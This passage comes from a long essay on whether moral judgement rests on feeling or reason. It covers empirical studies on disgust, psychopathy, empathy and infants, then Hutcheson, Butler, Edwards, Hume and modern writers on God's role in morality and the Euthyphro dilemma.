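People who are easily disgusted also tend to be stricter moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 across 72,443 people, so differences in how easily people are disgusted predict about 5 per cent of the variation in strictness. Landy and Goodwin explain how this could happen even if disgust doesn't influence judgement. We often meet dog mess or body odour because somebody has broken a rule of hygiene, so strict people may notice these things more and be disgusted more often. Political conservatives are also more easily disgusted on average and, at least in some circumstances, more inclined to punish.

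### Inference without awareness

The philosopher Joshua May took the weakness of these effects as a reason to give emotion a smaller role. In 2018 he argued that moral judgements usually result from reasoning, much of it quick and unconscious. People judge an act differently depending on whether the agent meant to do harm and whether he used his own physical force, for example by pushing someone instead of pulling a lever. May thinks people have general principles about such features and apply them without noticing. On this view, a reader of J.'s story quickly infers that the neighbour accepted a large favour, knew that he had, and refused an easy chance to return it. Any anger she feels might direct her attention to these facts or distract her from them, but it does not produce her judgement.

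Kauppinen replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia that sentimentalists never depended on incidental emotion. Their main evidence is that people condemn the same sorts of things that make them angry or upset for other reasons. Apes get angry about these things too. A sentimentalist can explain the match by saying that the emotion leads to the condemnation, but a rationalist has to treat it as a coincidence. Like Hume, Kauppinen allows that people may first reason about the facts, consciously or not.

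The objection that a smelly room is a poor test of Hume's view is sound. The argument that anger and moral verdicts would match only by coincidence if reason produced the verdicts is less convincing. Injuries make both apes and people angry, and a rationalist may say that reason condemns injuries because they are bad for the victim. The anger and the verdict would then match because both respond to the same injury.

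May's evidence does not settle the matter either, because emotions also respond to what an agent intended, as in Hutcheson's contrast between a punch and a falling roof tile. If a reader's verdict on the neighbour changes when she learns that he had just lost his job and could not afford the diving course, she may have drawn a new inference or stopped being angry.

Royzman and colleagues came closer to a fair test by studying feelings about the act itself. They described dilemmas in which a person could prevent serious harm only by committing incest, and measured how much disgust and sympathy each participant felt. If the stronger feeling decides the verdict, participants who felt more disgust than sympathy should have rejected the incest. But participants' beliefs about which choice would do least harm predicted their verdicts better than their feelings did.

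In another study, Royzman's team asked about a dinner guest who spits into a napkin. Participants' condemnation of him depended less on their disgust than on whether they thought he had affected somebody badly. This fits poorly with Nichols's view that people take such rules seriously because of the disgust behind them. It fits better with Smith's account, because people may find out how the other guests are affected by imagining themselves at the table. Royzman's results therefore count against the idea that the strongest feeling determines the judgement, but not against the idea that people need some concern for others before harm matters to them.

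### Psychopaths and brain damage

To find out whether moral judgement requires concern for others, psychologists have studied psychopaths, who seem to lack it. Psychopaths feel little guilt or sympathy, although many are quite intelligent. Researchers ask them whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting a classmate would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine.

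In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair reported that a small sample of psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They treated breaches of convention as seriously as hitting, whereas he had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of convention. Blair suggested that the inmates hoped for release and wanted to show that they had learned the rules.

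In a later study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in advance how many acts on a list were wrong only because of a rule, so nobody could look good by calling everything wrong. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others did.

Blair's result supported Nichols's theory, but Aharoni's study has much weakened that support. Even if some psychopaths do make poor moral judgements, their lack of feeling may not be the reason. Heidi Maibom, and later May, argue that faults in their reasoning explain these judgements better.

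Aharoni's result does not refute sentimentalism, because a person can sort acts correctly by using other people's standards. A colour-blind person knows that the top traffic light is red. A psychopath may similarly know that people object to violence even when the rules allow it, without objecting to it himself. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because sentimentalists can count a psychopath's wrong answers as support and dismiss his right answers as repetition of what he has heard.

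Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies behind the lower forehead, and people with damage to it often lose much of their guilt and compassion while keeping their general intelligence. Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave a few such patients moral dilemmas. The patients were more willing than other people to say that someone should kill one person with his own hands to save several others. In dilemmas that did not involve harming someone so directly, they answered much as everyone else did.

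This seems to support the psychologist Joshua Greene, who used brain scans and reaction times to argue that gut feelings lead people to reject such killings, while conscious reasoning leads them to favour saving the greater number. Guy Kahane objects that Greene's examples don't separate two differences, because in most of them the answer that saves more lives is also the counterintuitive one. He argues from a wider range of cases that quick processes produce whichever answer seems intuitive, and that people have to think harder to reach a counterintuitive one. If so, the injury may have weakened the patients' resistance to counterintuitive answers rather than their support for a particular moral theory.

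Koenigs's patients still thought that some acts were right and others wrong. This is a problem for the view that a person must feel an emotion each time she makes a moral judgement, but much less so for Nichols or Kauppinen, who accept that people can judge calmly by standards that depend on emotions they had earlier. The patients suffered their brain damage as adults, after a normal childhood in which they could have acquired those standards.

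### Empathy and the wish to escape

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson turned Hutcheson's argument from compassion into an experiment. His participants watched a woman called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Batson told some participants that they could leave soon if they did not help, and others that they would have to keep watching. He also led some to feel more empathy for her, for example by telling them she shared their values and interests.

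If people help only to relieve their own distress, most of those who could leave should have left. Participants with little empathy did tend to leave when they could, but those with more empathy usually offered to take the shocks whether or not they could leave. In later experiments Batson tested other selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt and winning praise, and generally found that they did not explain the helping either.

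An egoist can still reply, as before, that leaving would not stop people thinking about Elaine. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that empathy makes people feel at one with the sufferer, so they are in a sense helping themselves when they help her. Egoism remains possible given these replies, but each relies on a less obvious benefit than the one before, and Hutcheson's explanation is simpler.

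These experiments support the claim that benevolence is a motive, but they are much weaker evidence about moral judgement, as another of Batson's studies shows. He asked people whether they would move a seriously ill child up a waiting list, ahead of other children who had waited longer or needed treatment more. Those he had encouraged to imagine the child's feelings were more likely to do it, though people generally thought the decision unfair. This is a problem for Slote, who identifies approval with sharing an agent's empathy, but Hume would have seen it as a reason to take up the common point of view.

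### Babies and helpers

Hutcheson thought the moral sense is innate, and pointed to how small children respond when they first begin to notice actions. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to confirm this with babies too young to talk. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenter offered them both characters, most of the babies reached for the helper.

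Studies of this kind are usually small. In a replication by Hamlin and Brandon Woo, 23 of 32 babies (72 per cent) chose the helper. With so few babies, the true figure could easily be as low as 55 per cent or as high as 84 per cent.

A group called ManyBabies, which included Hamlin, therefore organised a much larger test in 37 laboratories with about 1,000 babies. The results, published in 2024 in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, are evidence against a preference for the helper in the hill scene. The team concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

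Researchers have also used scenes other than the hill. A later preprint, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, brings together 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months, who saw characters help, comfort or share fairly. It also acknowledges that the failure of the large study raises doubts about how robust such findings are. Until findings from other scenes hold up in an equally large study, the research on babies gives Hutcheson little support. Even a reliable preference for the helper would not be enough to confirm his view, since a baby might reach for the helper simply because she likes to see a climber reach the top.

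### Watching eyes and punishment

Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested the love of esteem in a university coffee room, where people paid for their drinks by putting money in an honesty box. In some weeks the notice above the box had a picture of flowers, and in others a picture of eyes. People paid more in the weeks with the eyes, though nobody was watching them.

Later reviews of such studies reach different conclusions, partly because they cover different behaviour. Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined experiments on generosity, many of them laboratory games with small sums of money, and found that pictures of eyes had no reliable effect on it. Keith Dear and colleagues found that such pictures reduce littering, theft and similar behaviour. Perhaps people who feel watched are more anxious to avoid blame than to earn praise, but the studies also took place in very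 different settings. A picture is also a poor substitute for an audience that can remember and gossip. None of these studies tested whether people who feel watched think differently about what is right.

Jillian Jordan and colleagues studied why people punish, a question related to moral judgement. In their games, one player sees another refuse to share money with a third, and can pay to have the selfish player fined. Onlookers then decide how much money to trust the first player with. They trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and punishers did return more of the money. Players were less likely to punish when they could earn trust by helping someone directly.

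Jordan's results suggest that the people of the imaginary fishing village, who seemed to gain nothing by disapproving of a stingy fisherman on a distant coast, could gain one another's trust by doing so, since a woman who condemns stinginess abroad will seem less likely to be stingy at home. The love of esteem may therefore help explain why people express disapproval of strangers and sometimes pay to do so. But condemning the fisherman earns her trust only if her neighbours already prefer people who share.

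## Whether moral feelings need a divine source

Hutcheson thought that people admire those who share because God made them that way. Many of the philosophers who first explained moral judgement by feelings believed in God, and they gave him up to four jobs:

- **Cause:** God gave people the feelings with which they judge.
- **Guarantee:** God made sure that these feelings approve of the right things.
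- **Authority:** God is the reason why people ought to follow their moral judgements.
- **Sanction:** God rewards people who do right and punishes people who do wrong.

A philosopher can give God some of these roles and not others. Pufendorf, for example, gave him the roles of authority and sanction. When J.'s neighbour asks why he should care what impartial people think of him, he is asking about authority. Telling him that God caused their feelings would not answer his question.

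### Hutcheson's benevolent designer

In the preface to the *Inquiry*, Hutcheson explained why God would give people a moral sense when they already had reason. He thought human reason was so weak, and people so distracted by their needs, that few could ever have worked through the long inferences that show which actions benefit them overall. So, he argued, God made virtue attractive and gave people strong affections that move them to it, almost as quickly as other instincts move them to protect their bodies.

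This makes God the cause of the moral sense, and Hutcheson also treated him as its guarantee. He admitted that God could have given people the opposite sense, one that approved of cruelty and fraud. But such people would still want food and safety, and would soon notice that they got more of both by treating each other well. Their moral sense would make them uneasy whenever they did, so they would be miserable however they acted. Hutcheson concluded that a God who wanted people to be happy would give them the sense they actually have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that God approves of benevolence and made people able to approve of it too.

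God's benevolence guarantees less about the moral sense than it appears to. If God wants people to be happy, we can expect the moral sense to favour what makes them happy. But to conclude that these are the right things to favour, we must already approve of happiness, and Hutcheson thought we do this through the moral sense itself. Creatures who admired cruelty could argue in the same way that their cruel maker had equipped them well. The rationalist John Balguy complained that Hutcheson had made virtue arbitrary.

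Hutcheson did not base the authority of morality on God's commands. He argued that if "good" just meant "in accordance with God's will", calling God's laws good would mean only that God wills what he wills or, in words Hutcheson added later, that "his Will is conformable to his Will" (Faded Page, 2010). But people who praise God's laws mean that the laws aim at everyone's good, so they must already approve of that aim. Hutcheson had used the same kind of argument against tracing morality to the love of esteem.

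Hutcheson likewise based God's right to rule on God's wisdom and goodness, adding that God has none of the needs that lead human rulers to harm their subjects. Some other writers argued that God may rule his creatures because he made them and therefore owns them. Hutcheson did not think that an exceptionally wise and good person would have a similar right to rule, because nobody can prove such superiority well enough for his subjects to feel safe.

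Hutcheson accepted divine rewards and punishments as a way of making God's laws effective, but denied that they make anyone virtuous. In a note to the *Inquiry*, he pointed out that the Bible promises rewards in this life as well as the next, and that nobody ever thought it virtuous to act only for the rewards in this one. He also discussed a verse in which Christ endures the cross for a future joy, and mentioned a rival translation in which Christ endures it *instead of* a joy he could have had. If J. had mended the roof only because he expected payment in heaven, Hutcheson would have thought no better of him than if he had done it for the 600 euros.

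### Butler and the design of conscience

Unlike Hutcheson, Butler relied on God's design for the authority of morality. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he compared human nature to a watch. Someone who has seen all the parts of a watch does not know what a watch is until he knows how they fit together and that the watch is for telling time. Similarly, human nature contains appetites, affections, self-love and conscience, and we don't understand it until we know which of them is meant to govern the others.

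Butler argued that one motive can be superior to another without being stronger. In his example, an animal that takes the bait in a trap follows its strongest appetite and so acts according to its nature. A man who takes the bait knowing that it will ruin him also follows his strongest appetite, but he acts against his nature, because a reasonable concern for oneself ranks above a passing appetite. Butler thought that conscience ranks above other motives because it passes judgement on them. Greed can overpower conscience, but that gives it no more authority than a mob gains by overpowering a lawful government.

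Butler's account of conscience explains how a moral judgement can have a claim on someone whom it fails to move, which many sentimentalists find difficult to explain. It also allows people to follow their conscience without thinking about God, although Butler believed that God had given them conscience as their guide and would eventually confirm its verdicts.

Butler used the same idea to defend his view that there is more to virtue than benevolence. In his dissertation on virtue, he wrote that God might care only about happiness. But God might also have foreseen that people would be happier if they hated theft and lying in themselves, and made them that way. People would then be right to condemn a theft that does no harm on balance, even if God made them condemn it for the sake of the general happiness.

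Conscience may judge our other motives without having any right to be obeyed, just as a meddlesome aunt may judge everything her family does. Butler can answer that conscience, unlike the aunt, was designed by God to govern. But a designer may want something bad, as when a breeder raises a dog to fight. Butler therefore needs the designer to be good, and he has to explain how people can know this, which was Hutcheson's question about God's laws. He could reply that people have to use their conscience even to ask whether they should obey it. That would make conscience hard to escape, but its authority would no longer come from God's design.

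### Edwards on kindness within a circle

Jonathan Edwards, a Calvinist theologian in colonial New England, thought that most of what people admire as virtue is not true virtue. In *A Dissertation Concerning The Nature Of True Virtue*, published in 1765 after his death, he compared limited kindness to a few notes that sound well together but clash with the rest of the tune. A man who loves his family and is hostile to everyone else seems virtuous only to someone who considers only the family.

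Edwards defined true virtue as "benevolence to being in general", meaning goodwill towards everything that has perception and will. Love for particular people can be truly virtuous too, as long as it grows out of this general disposition. If J. helped his neighbour because he wishes everybody well, his help was truly virtuous, but it was not if he only has a soft spot for people on his own street.

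Edwards supported the definition by arguing that virtue cannot begin with the love of virtue. If it did, the virtue we love would itself be a love of virtue, so we would be loving the love of virtue, and so on without end. It cannot begin with gratitude either, because gratitude responds to benevolence that someone else has already shown. Edwards concluded that the first virtuous love must be for beings simply because they exist, not because of any merit in them.

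Edwards then argued that if we love beings because they exist, we should love most whatever has the most existence, other things being equal. Since God has infinitely more existence than everything else combined, he concluded, true virtue must consist chiefly in love of God. He anticipated the objection that benevolence is for those we can help, and that we cannot help God. He replied that we can also show goodwill by rejoicing in another's happiness, and that the same objection would rule out gratitude to God, since we can't repay him either.

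Edwards's criticism of narrow kindness is convincing, and it does not depend on God. Hutcheson said much the same about robbers who are loyal to one another, and an atheist could agree with both of them. The step from loving all beings to loving God above all is much weaker. Edwards compared virtue to gold, because a large amount of gold is worth more than a small amount of the same quality. That may be a reason to value two kind people more than one, but it does not show that one being can have more existence than another, or that it should receive more love if it does. People also usually decide whom to be kind to by looking at who needs it, and God needs nothing.

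Unlike Hutcheson, Edwards also denied that everyone can truly relish general benevolence in others. He held that people can do so only if they have it themselves, and as a Calvinist he believed that they have it only if God changes their hearts. He allowed that everyone has a natural conscience, by which they can recognise injustice and feel that it deserves punishment. But he thought that when people warm to a devoted parent or a loyal friend, they are often responding to something that only resembles virtue.

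### Hume's letters to Hutcheson

Hume tried to explain moral judgement without deciding what human beings are for. Hutcheson read the last part of the *Treatise* in manuscript. John Hill Burton's biography of Hume, available from Project Gutenberg, includes two of Hume's letters to Hutcheson about it.

In September 1739, Hume objected to Hutcheson's use of the word "natural" because it depended on what people exist for, a consideration he called "pretty uncertain and unphilosophical". He asked whether people are made for happiness or for virtue, for this life or the next, for themselves or for their Maker. He thought such questions were endless and had nothing to do with his own enquiry. The objection is more damaging to Butler than to Hutcheson, because Butler's account of conscience rests on what human nature is designed to do. Hume had sent Butler the first two volumes of the Treatise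 earlier that year.

Hutcheson had also complained that the manuscript lacked warmth in the cause of virtue. Hume answered that he was working as an anatomist, who exposes the hidden parts of the body, while a moralist is like a painter, who shows its grace. He thought an anatomist could give a painter good advice, but that it was hard to combine the two approaches in the same work.

The letter of March 1740 contains a more serious argument against Hutcheson's God:

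1. Moral judgement depends on sentiment, as Hume and Hutcheson agreed.
2. Reason is the same in all rational beings, but only experience can tell us whether other beings share our sentiments.
3. We have no experience of what superior beings feel.
4. So we have no grounds for thinking that morality concerns anything beyond "human nature and human life".

Hume wrote that he wished from his heart he could avoid this conclusion. He suggested that superior beings had given people moral feelings in the same way as bodily sensations, "which they possess not themselves". God could make creatures who admire kindness without admiring it himself, just as he could make creatures who get hungry without ever being hungry. On this account, God may still be the cause of moral feelings, but their existence is no evidence that he shares them.

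Hutcheson has a reasonable reply to Hume. A cook who has lost her sense of taste can still bake a cake to please her guests, and someone who watches her choose the ingredients may work out that she wants to please them. In the same way, God might want people to be happy, and arrange their feelings accordingly, without having any feelings like theirs. So Hume's argument undermines Hutcheson's claim that God approves of what we approve of, but not his claim that God is benevolent. To reject that claim as well, Hume had to look at evidence from the world.

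### The Supreme Will

At the end of the first appendix to the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume contrasted reason, which discovers things as they are, with taste, which colours them with our feelings and produces our sense of beauty and virtue. He wrote that the standard of reason is "eternal and inflexible, even by the will of the Supreme Being", while the standard of taste comes from the way animals are made, and so "is ultimately derived from that Supreme Will" which gave each being its nature.

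There is good reason to suspect that Hume was being careful. In 1739 he promised Hutcheson that he would alter most of the passages Hutcheson had found imprudent, although he thought Hutcheson "a little too delicate". The next year he warned Hutcheson that it would be imprudent for someone in Hutcheson's position to discuss whether morality concerns only human beings, unless he took the popular side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion*, scholars for much of the twentieth century agreed that Hume had removed nearly all the material on religion from the *Treatise* for fear of offending the religious establishment.

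However, Hume had also written in a private letter that superior beings implanted our moral feelings, so he may not have been merely protecting himself when he wrote the appendix. His sincerity matters less than it seems to, because the sentence treats God only as a cause. If we replace "Supreme Will" with "nature", the rest of the appendix still follows. Hume did not write that this will is good, or that people should follow their moral feelings because of their origin. Taken literally, the sentence is not very reassuring for a believer, since it implies that God could have made virtue different by making people different, though he could not have changed arithmetic.

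Hume also did not appeal to divine punishment. In the conclusion of the same book, he imagined a "sensible knave" who is generally honest but cheats when he is sure it will do no great harm to society. A preacher would warn the knave about the next life, but Hume offered him peace of mind and the pleasure of looking back on a decent life, and pointed out that clever cheats often get caught. He admitted that a man who felt no reluctance to cheat would probably not find any answer satisfactory, and he had no sanction or authority to offer such a man in place of God's.

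### An indifferent first cause

In Part XI of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, the sceptical character Philo lists four possibilities for the first causes of the universe: they might be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and evil, or neither good nor evil. He thinks the world's mixture of happiness and misery makes the first two unlikely, and that a struggle between good and evil powers would not produce such steady laws of nature. He concludes that the source of everything most probably cares no more about good and evil than about heat and cold. He compares it to a blind nature that pours out her children "without discernment or parental care".

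The philosophy blogger exapologist (2008), in *Hume's Version of the Problem of Evil in Part XI*, treats Hume's argument from evil as an argument to the best explanation, so it does not have to prove that a good God is impossible. Philo grants that a good God might have unknown reasons for allowing misery, so someone who already believes in such a God can go on believing. But Philo denies that anyone could infer God's goodness from the world as we find it, which Hutcheson had tried to do.

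Hutcheson could point to the moral sense itself and ask why an indifferent cause would produce creatures who admire kindness. Philo partly answers this by observing that each species has barely enough to live on, whereas an indulgent parent would have given more. Human kindness fits this pattern fairly well, because people care a great deal about their own children but little about strangers. This makes an indulgent designer less likely but does not explain why people care about anyone at all, and Hume had no account of how they came to do so.

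The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most readers think Philo speaks for Hume, but that Philo's remarks at the start of Part XII make this view harder to maintain. There Philo seems to accept that some kind of mind designed the world. He later allows that the cause of its order probably has some remote likeness to human intelligence. But he does not extend this likeness to human goodness. Even if Hume held these views, moral feelings would still have no divine guarantee.

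### Ritchie's argument from reliability

The philosopher and Anglican priest Angus Ritchie argues in *From Morality to Metaphysics* (2012) that moral judgement needs a guarantee after all. In outline, his argument runs:

1. When people deliberate about what to do, they have to assume that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels.
2. They also have to assume that they have some ability to find these truths.
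3. This ability needs an explanation.
4. Natural selection does not provide one, because it favours moral beliefs that help people to survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true.
5. So the explanation must involve a purpose, and the most satisfying one is that a good God wanted people to know what is good.

Ritchie thinks that secular philosophers who believe in independent moral truths can justify their moral beliefs by testing them against each other, but can't explain why human beings are any good at forming them. Similarly, if an old clock always showed the right time, you would be justified in relying on it, but you would still want to know who winds it.

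Many sentimentalists can answer the argument by denying its first premise. If calling the neighbour's conduct wrong means that any informed and impartial person would resent it, then it isn't surprising that people often get such things right, because they are predicting the reactions of people much like themselves. Ritchie would object that cruelty would then be acceptable if human feelings had turned out differently. His argument is hardest to answer for philosophers such as Roeser, who holds that we use our emotions to grasp moral facts that human feeling did not create. She has to explain why human emotions should enable us to grasp such facts.

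Erik Wielenberg, an atheist who believes in independent moral truths, proposes an explanation in *Robust Ethics* (2014) of why moral beliefs match moral facts. A falling barometer and a storm go together because low air pressure causes both, although neither causes the other. Wielenberg thinks that certain mental abilities, such as the ability to reason, similarly connect moral beliefs with moral facts. On his account, these abilities give a creature moral rights, and they also allow it to think about whether it has rights and lead it to believe that it does. Creatures who believe that they have rights therefore tend to be correct, although nobody arranged this.

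An obvious objection is that Wielenberg assumes that these mental abilities give a creature rights, which is itself a moral claim. Creatures with the same abilities might have come to believe that only the strong have rights, and we would need a reason to think that they were wrong and we were right. Wielenberg's defenders can answer that we always have to rely on a faculty when we explain why it works. Biologists, for example, use their own eyes to find out why human eyes are reliable. This is a fair answer, but Wielenberg's explanation covers only beliefs about rights. It would need a further step to explain how people know that the neighbour was ungrateful to J., since ingratitude need not violate anyone's rights.

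Ritchie's explanation covers more, but it also starts from a moral claim, because he has to assume that a good God would want people to know what is good. It also has trouble explaining moral mistakes. For many centuries, people in many societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. If God gave people their moral faculties, he seems to have been as sparing with them as Philo thought nature was with everything else. Ritchie can say that God only made moral knowledge possible and left people free to neglect it. But the more error he allows for, the less reliability he needs God to explain.

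### The Euthyphro dilemma

Ritchie's argument also raises the question of how moral truths relate to God. Plato posed an early version in the dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. Most Greeks would have thought the prosecution impious, but he defends it by saying that the gods have done similar things. He tries to define the holy as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

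Modern philosophers usually frame this question in terms of goodness and God's commands. If kindness is good only because God commands it, cruelty would have been good if he had commanded that, and we would be saying little when we called God good. Hutcheson also made this objection. If God commands kindness because it is already good, it would be good without his command. God might still have made us able to recognise goodness, as Ritchie believes, but he would not be what makes anything good.

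According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Morality* (2006), Socrates thought that the gods love the holy because it is holy, but he did not think this separated morality from religion. He hints at the end of the *Euthyphro* that we serve the gods well by doing good. So a believer can accept that goodness does not depend on God and still have religious reasons for being good.

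Many theists want to tie goodness closely to God, and their best way of doing so is to say that goodness is God's nature and not his choice. On this view, God is essentially loving and just, so he could not have commanded cruelty for its own sake. He also doesn't have to consult a standard outside himself. William Alston compared God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. A table was a metre long if it matched the bar, and the bar didn't have to match anything else. Robert Adams argues in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that finite things are good because they resemble God, much as a liquid is water because it is H2O. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry, and on Adams's view they can recognise kindness as good without thinking about God.

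This is a strong reply to Hutcheson. He showed that people need some grasp of goodness before they can call God good, but it does not follow that goodness is independent of God. People knew what water was before they knew about hydrogen, yet water still depends on hydrogen. The reply also helps Ritchie, because God would only have to know himself to know what is good.

The dilemma returns in another form. We can ask whether love is good because God is loving, or whether it is good that God is loving because love is good. Theists who follow Alston give the first answer and say that explanations have to stop somewhere. Wielenberg agrees, but he would stop at truths such as that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. He points out that theists also have to leave some moral truths unexplained, such as that God is good. Neither side can blame the other for stopping. But it is easier to doubt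 that a perfectly loving being exists than to doubt that torture for fun is wrong, and most people would still think it wrong if they became convinced that there was no such being. A theist can reply that these people would have failed to notice what makes it wrong.

The comparison with the metre also does not answer J.'s neighbour's question. A person can know exactly how long a metre is without wanting anything to be that length. Similarly, the neighbour can learn that his meanness is unlike God without wanting to be more like God. Adams would add that a loving God has commanded him to treat J. fairly, and that we have a reason to obey commands from someone who loves us. This may well move the neighbour if he already values being loved and thinks that love deserves some return. But he did not think J.'s kindness deserved even a lunch when J. worked on his roof for a day for free.

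## The objection that feelings only move the question

Sentimentalists who do without God have only human nature with which to explain moral judgement. Critics reply that tracing the verdict on J.'s neighbour to a disposition only moves the question to the disposition. Set out in full, this relocation objection runs:

1. Sentimentalists explain moral judgement by a disposition to feel approval and disapproval.
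2. This disposition needs explaining in the same way as the judgement did.
3. An explanation that leaves a question of the same kind has not answered the original question.
4. So sentimentalists have explained nothing.

If any request for a further cause counts as a question of the same kind, the third premise rules out good explanations. A doctor who traces a fever to malaria has explained the fever even if she doesn't know how the parasite evolved. But someone who says that the earth doesn't fall because it rests on an elephant has explained nothing, since the elephant is heavy too and should also fall.

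Whether a moral disposition is more like the parasite or the elephant depends on the critic's question. The question may be how people came to have the disposition, whether it leads them to approve of the right things, or why anyone should act on it.

### Where an explanation may stop

Hume answered the question about origins in a footnote to section V of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He had argued that we approve of useful qualities because we care about the people who benefit from them. He then wrote that we need not ask why we care, because we "must stop somewhere in our examination of causes". He thought that every science has some principles that nobody can hope to derive from more general ones.

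Hume gives two reasons in the footnote for stopping at fellow-feeling. The first is that it probably cannot be reduced to anything simpler, despite other philosophers' attempts. This was a risky guess, and biologists have since proposed evolutionary explanations of fellow-feeling. His second reason is that such a reduction would belong to a different subject even if it succeeded. This reason holds whatever biologists find. Newton explained the planets' orbits by gravity without knowing what causes gravity, and a later discovery of its cause would not have shown that his explanation was empty.

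A philosopher who explains moral judgements by a disposition, such as fellow-feeling, can fairly leave the disposition itself unexplained if there is evidence for it apart from those judgements. Hume gave some when he asked whether a man out walking would tread as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. The man isn't judging anybody, but he avoids the toes, so he seems to care at least a little about other people's pain. The disposition should also explain more than the one fact that led the philosopher to propose it. And the philosopher should admit that he has left a question open, as Hume did when he said that he would treat fellow-feeling as basic for the purposes of his inquiry.

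### The sleeping power of opium

Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) ends with a mock examination in which a would-be doctor has to say why opium puts people to sleep. He answers in comic Latin that it contains a sleeping power, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The joke is that this delights the examiners, though he has only restated the effect and called it a cause.

A critic could make the same joke about Hutcheson, who explained why people approve of kindness by saying they have a sense whose nature is to approve of it. The joke is slightly unfair to both men, because the candidate at least said that the opium caused the sleep, not the wine the patient drank with it. Hutcheson likewise ruled out self-interest and deliberate choice as the sources of approval.

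But once those are out of the way, the moral sense explains very little. We cannot predict from it whether people will feel more strongly about a kindness done nearby than one done far away, or what they will think of Butler's thief, whose theft does no harm on balance. Hutcheson could find out what the moral sense favours only by collecting examples of what people approve of. He also added separate senses of beauty and honour, rather as a chemist might explain the effect of each drug by giving it a power of its own. Smith added that if nature had meant a special feeling of this kind to govern human life, it was surprising that nobody had named it until recently.

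Sympathy passes the test more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a more economical and systematic explanation than an innate moral sense, and Hume's examples in the *Enquiry* show why. We feel uncomfortable when someone stutters. A sentence full of harsh syllables is unpleasant even to read silently because, Hume thought, we imagine someone struggling to pronounce it. He also thought the poet Sannazaro was wrong to move pastoral poetry from the fields to the seashore, because readers then think of the toil and danger of fishermen. None of these reactions is a moral judgement, so they are evidence of sympathy from outside morality. Sympathy would also lead people to feel more for those close to them, as they do.

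Hume's later account is more open to this objection than his earlier one. In the *Treatise*, he explained step by step how sympathy works. According to *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020), he reinterpreted both "sympathy" and "humanity" after rejecting the egoism he seems to have started from. In the *Enquiry*, he mostly assumes that other people's happiness pleases us. He calls this tendency "humanity" and uses it to explain why kindness pleases us, which is closer to the empty explanation in Molière's joke, although the examples of the stutterer and the fishermen still support his account.

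### If human nature admired cruelty

A critic could accept all this and still ask whether people are disposed to approve of the right things. If God had made people admire cruelty, would cruelty be good?

John Balguy, an English clergyman, made this objection to Hutcheson in *The Foundation of Moral Goodness*, published anonymously in 1728. He argued that virtue would be arbitrary if it depended on instincts, because God could have given us the opposite instincts or could reverse the ones we have at any time. Balguy also thought it absurd that beings with reason and free will should be incapable of virtue merely because they lacked a kind instinct. In his view, any intelligent being can see that it ought to be grateful to a benefactor, whatever it feels.

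Richard Price, a Welsh dissenting minister, developed the attack in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). If approval comes from a sense God implanted in us, Price argued, virtue is a matter of taste, and kindness is good only in the way honey is sweet. He believed that we recognise right and wrong with our understanding. We can see that there is something right in keeping a promise and something wrong in telling a lie, even when the lie would make people happier. Creatures who enjoyed treachery would therefore be mistaken about it, just as if they thought seven and five made thirteen.

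Hutcheson replies that creatures with an inverted moral sense would be miserable. This may explain why a kind God would not create them, but it does not explain what would make them wrong.

Hume described a creature of this kind in the *Enquiry*. It is wholly malicious, so disorder and misery please it, and it disapproves of anything that does people good. Hume doubted that any human being had ever been like this, and suggested that even Nero might have been cruel out of fear and resentment rather than for the sake of cruelty. But Balguy asked what would follow if people were like this, so it hardly matters that they aren't.

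Hume makes the question harder by defining virtue as any mental quality or action that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". Under this definition, cruelty would be a virtue if the spectators were malicious enough to approve of it. He presumably meant human spectators. He wrote that people will care somewhat about the public good while "the human heart is compounded of the same elements as at present", but he did not say what we should think if those elements changed.

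Sentimentalists who only want to explain moral judgements need not answer the objection. They claim that feelings cause us to condemn cruelty, which could be true even if Price were right about what makes cruelty wrong. But if he were right, they would have to explain why our feelings happen to agree with his independent truths, the difficulty Ritchie raised for Roeser. Sentimentalists who think that morality itself depends on feeling need a direct answer to Balguy.

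### Is the moral sense itself right?

Hutcheson had already faced a version of this problem in 1725, when he exchanged letters with Gilbert Burnet in the *London Journal*. *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* (Boeker 2022) describes the exchange. Burnet wrote that even when an action pleased his moral sense, he wanted a further test of whether that sense was right. Until he had one, he could enjoy the pleasure only with "a secret uneasiness".

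Hutcheson agreed that the moral sense can mislead us, but pointed out that our eyes can too. We use reason to correct mistakes about the size or shape of a distant tower, and nobody concludes that our ideas of size and shape come from reason. Similarly, someone who admires a generous donor may stop admiring him when she learns that the money was stolen. Reason has corrected her view of the facts, and her moral sense has responded to the corrected view. According to the Online Library of Liberty's *Hutcheson and the Passions*, Hutcheson held that even when we mistake a malicious man for a kind one, we approve of the kindness we think we see.

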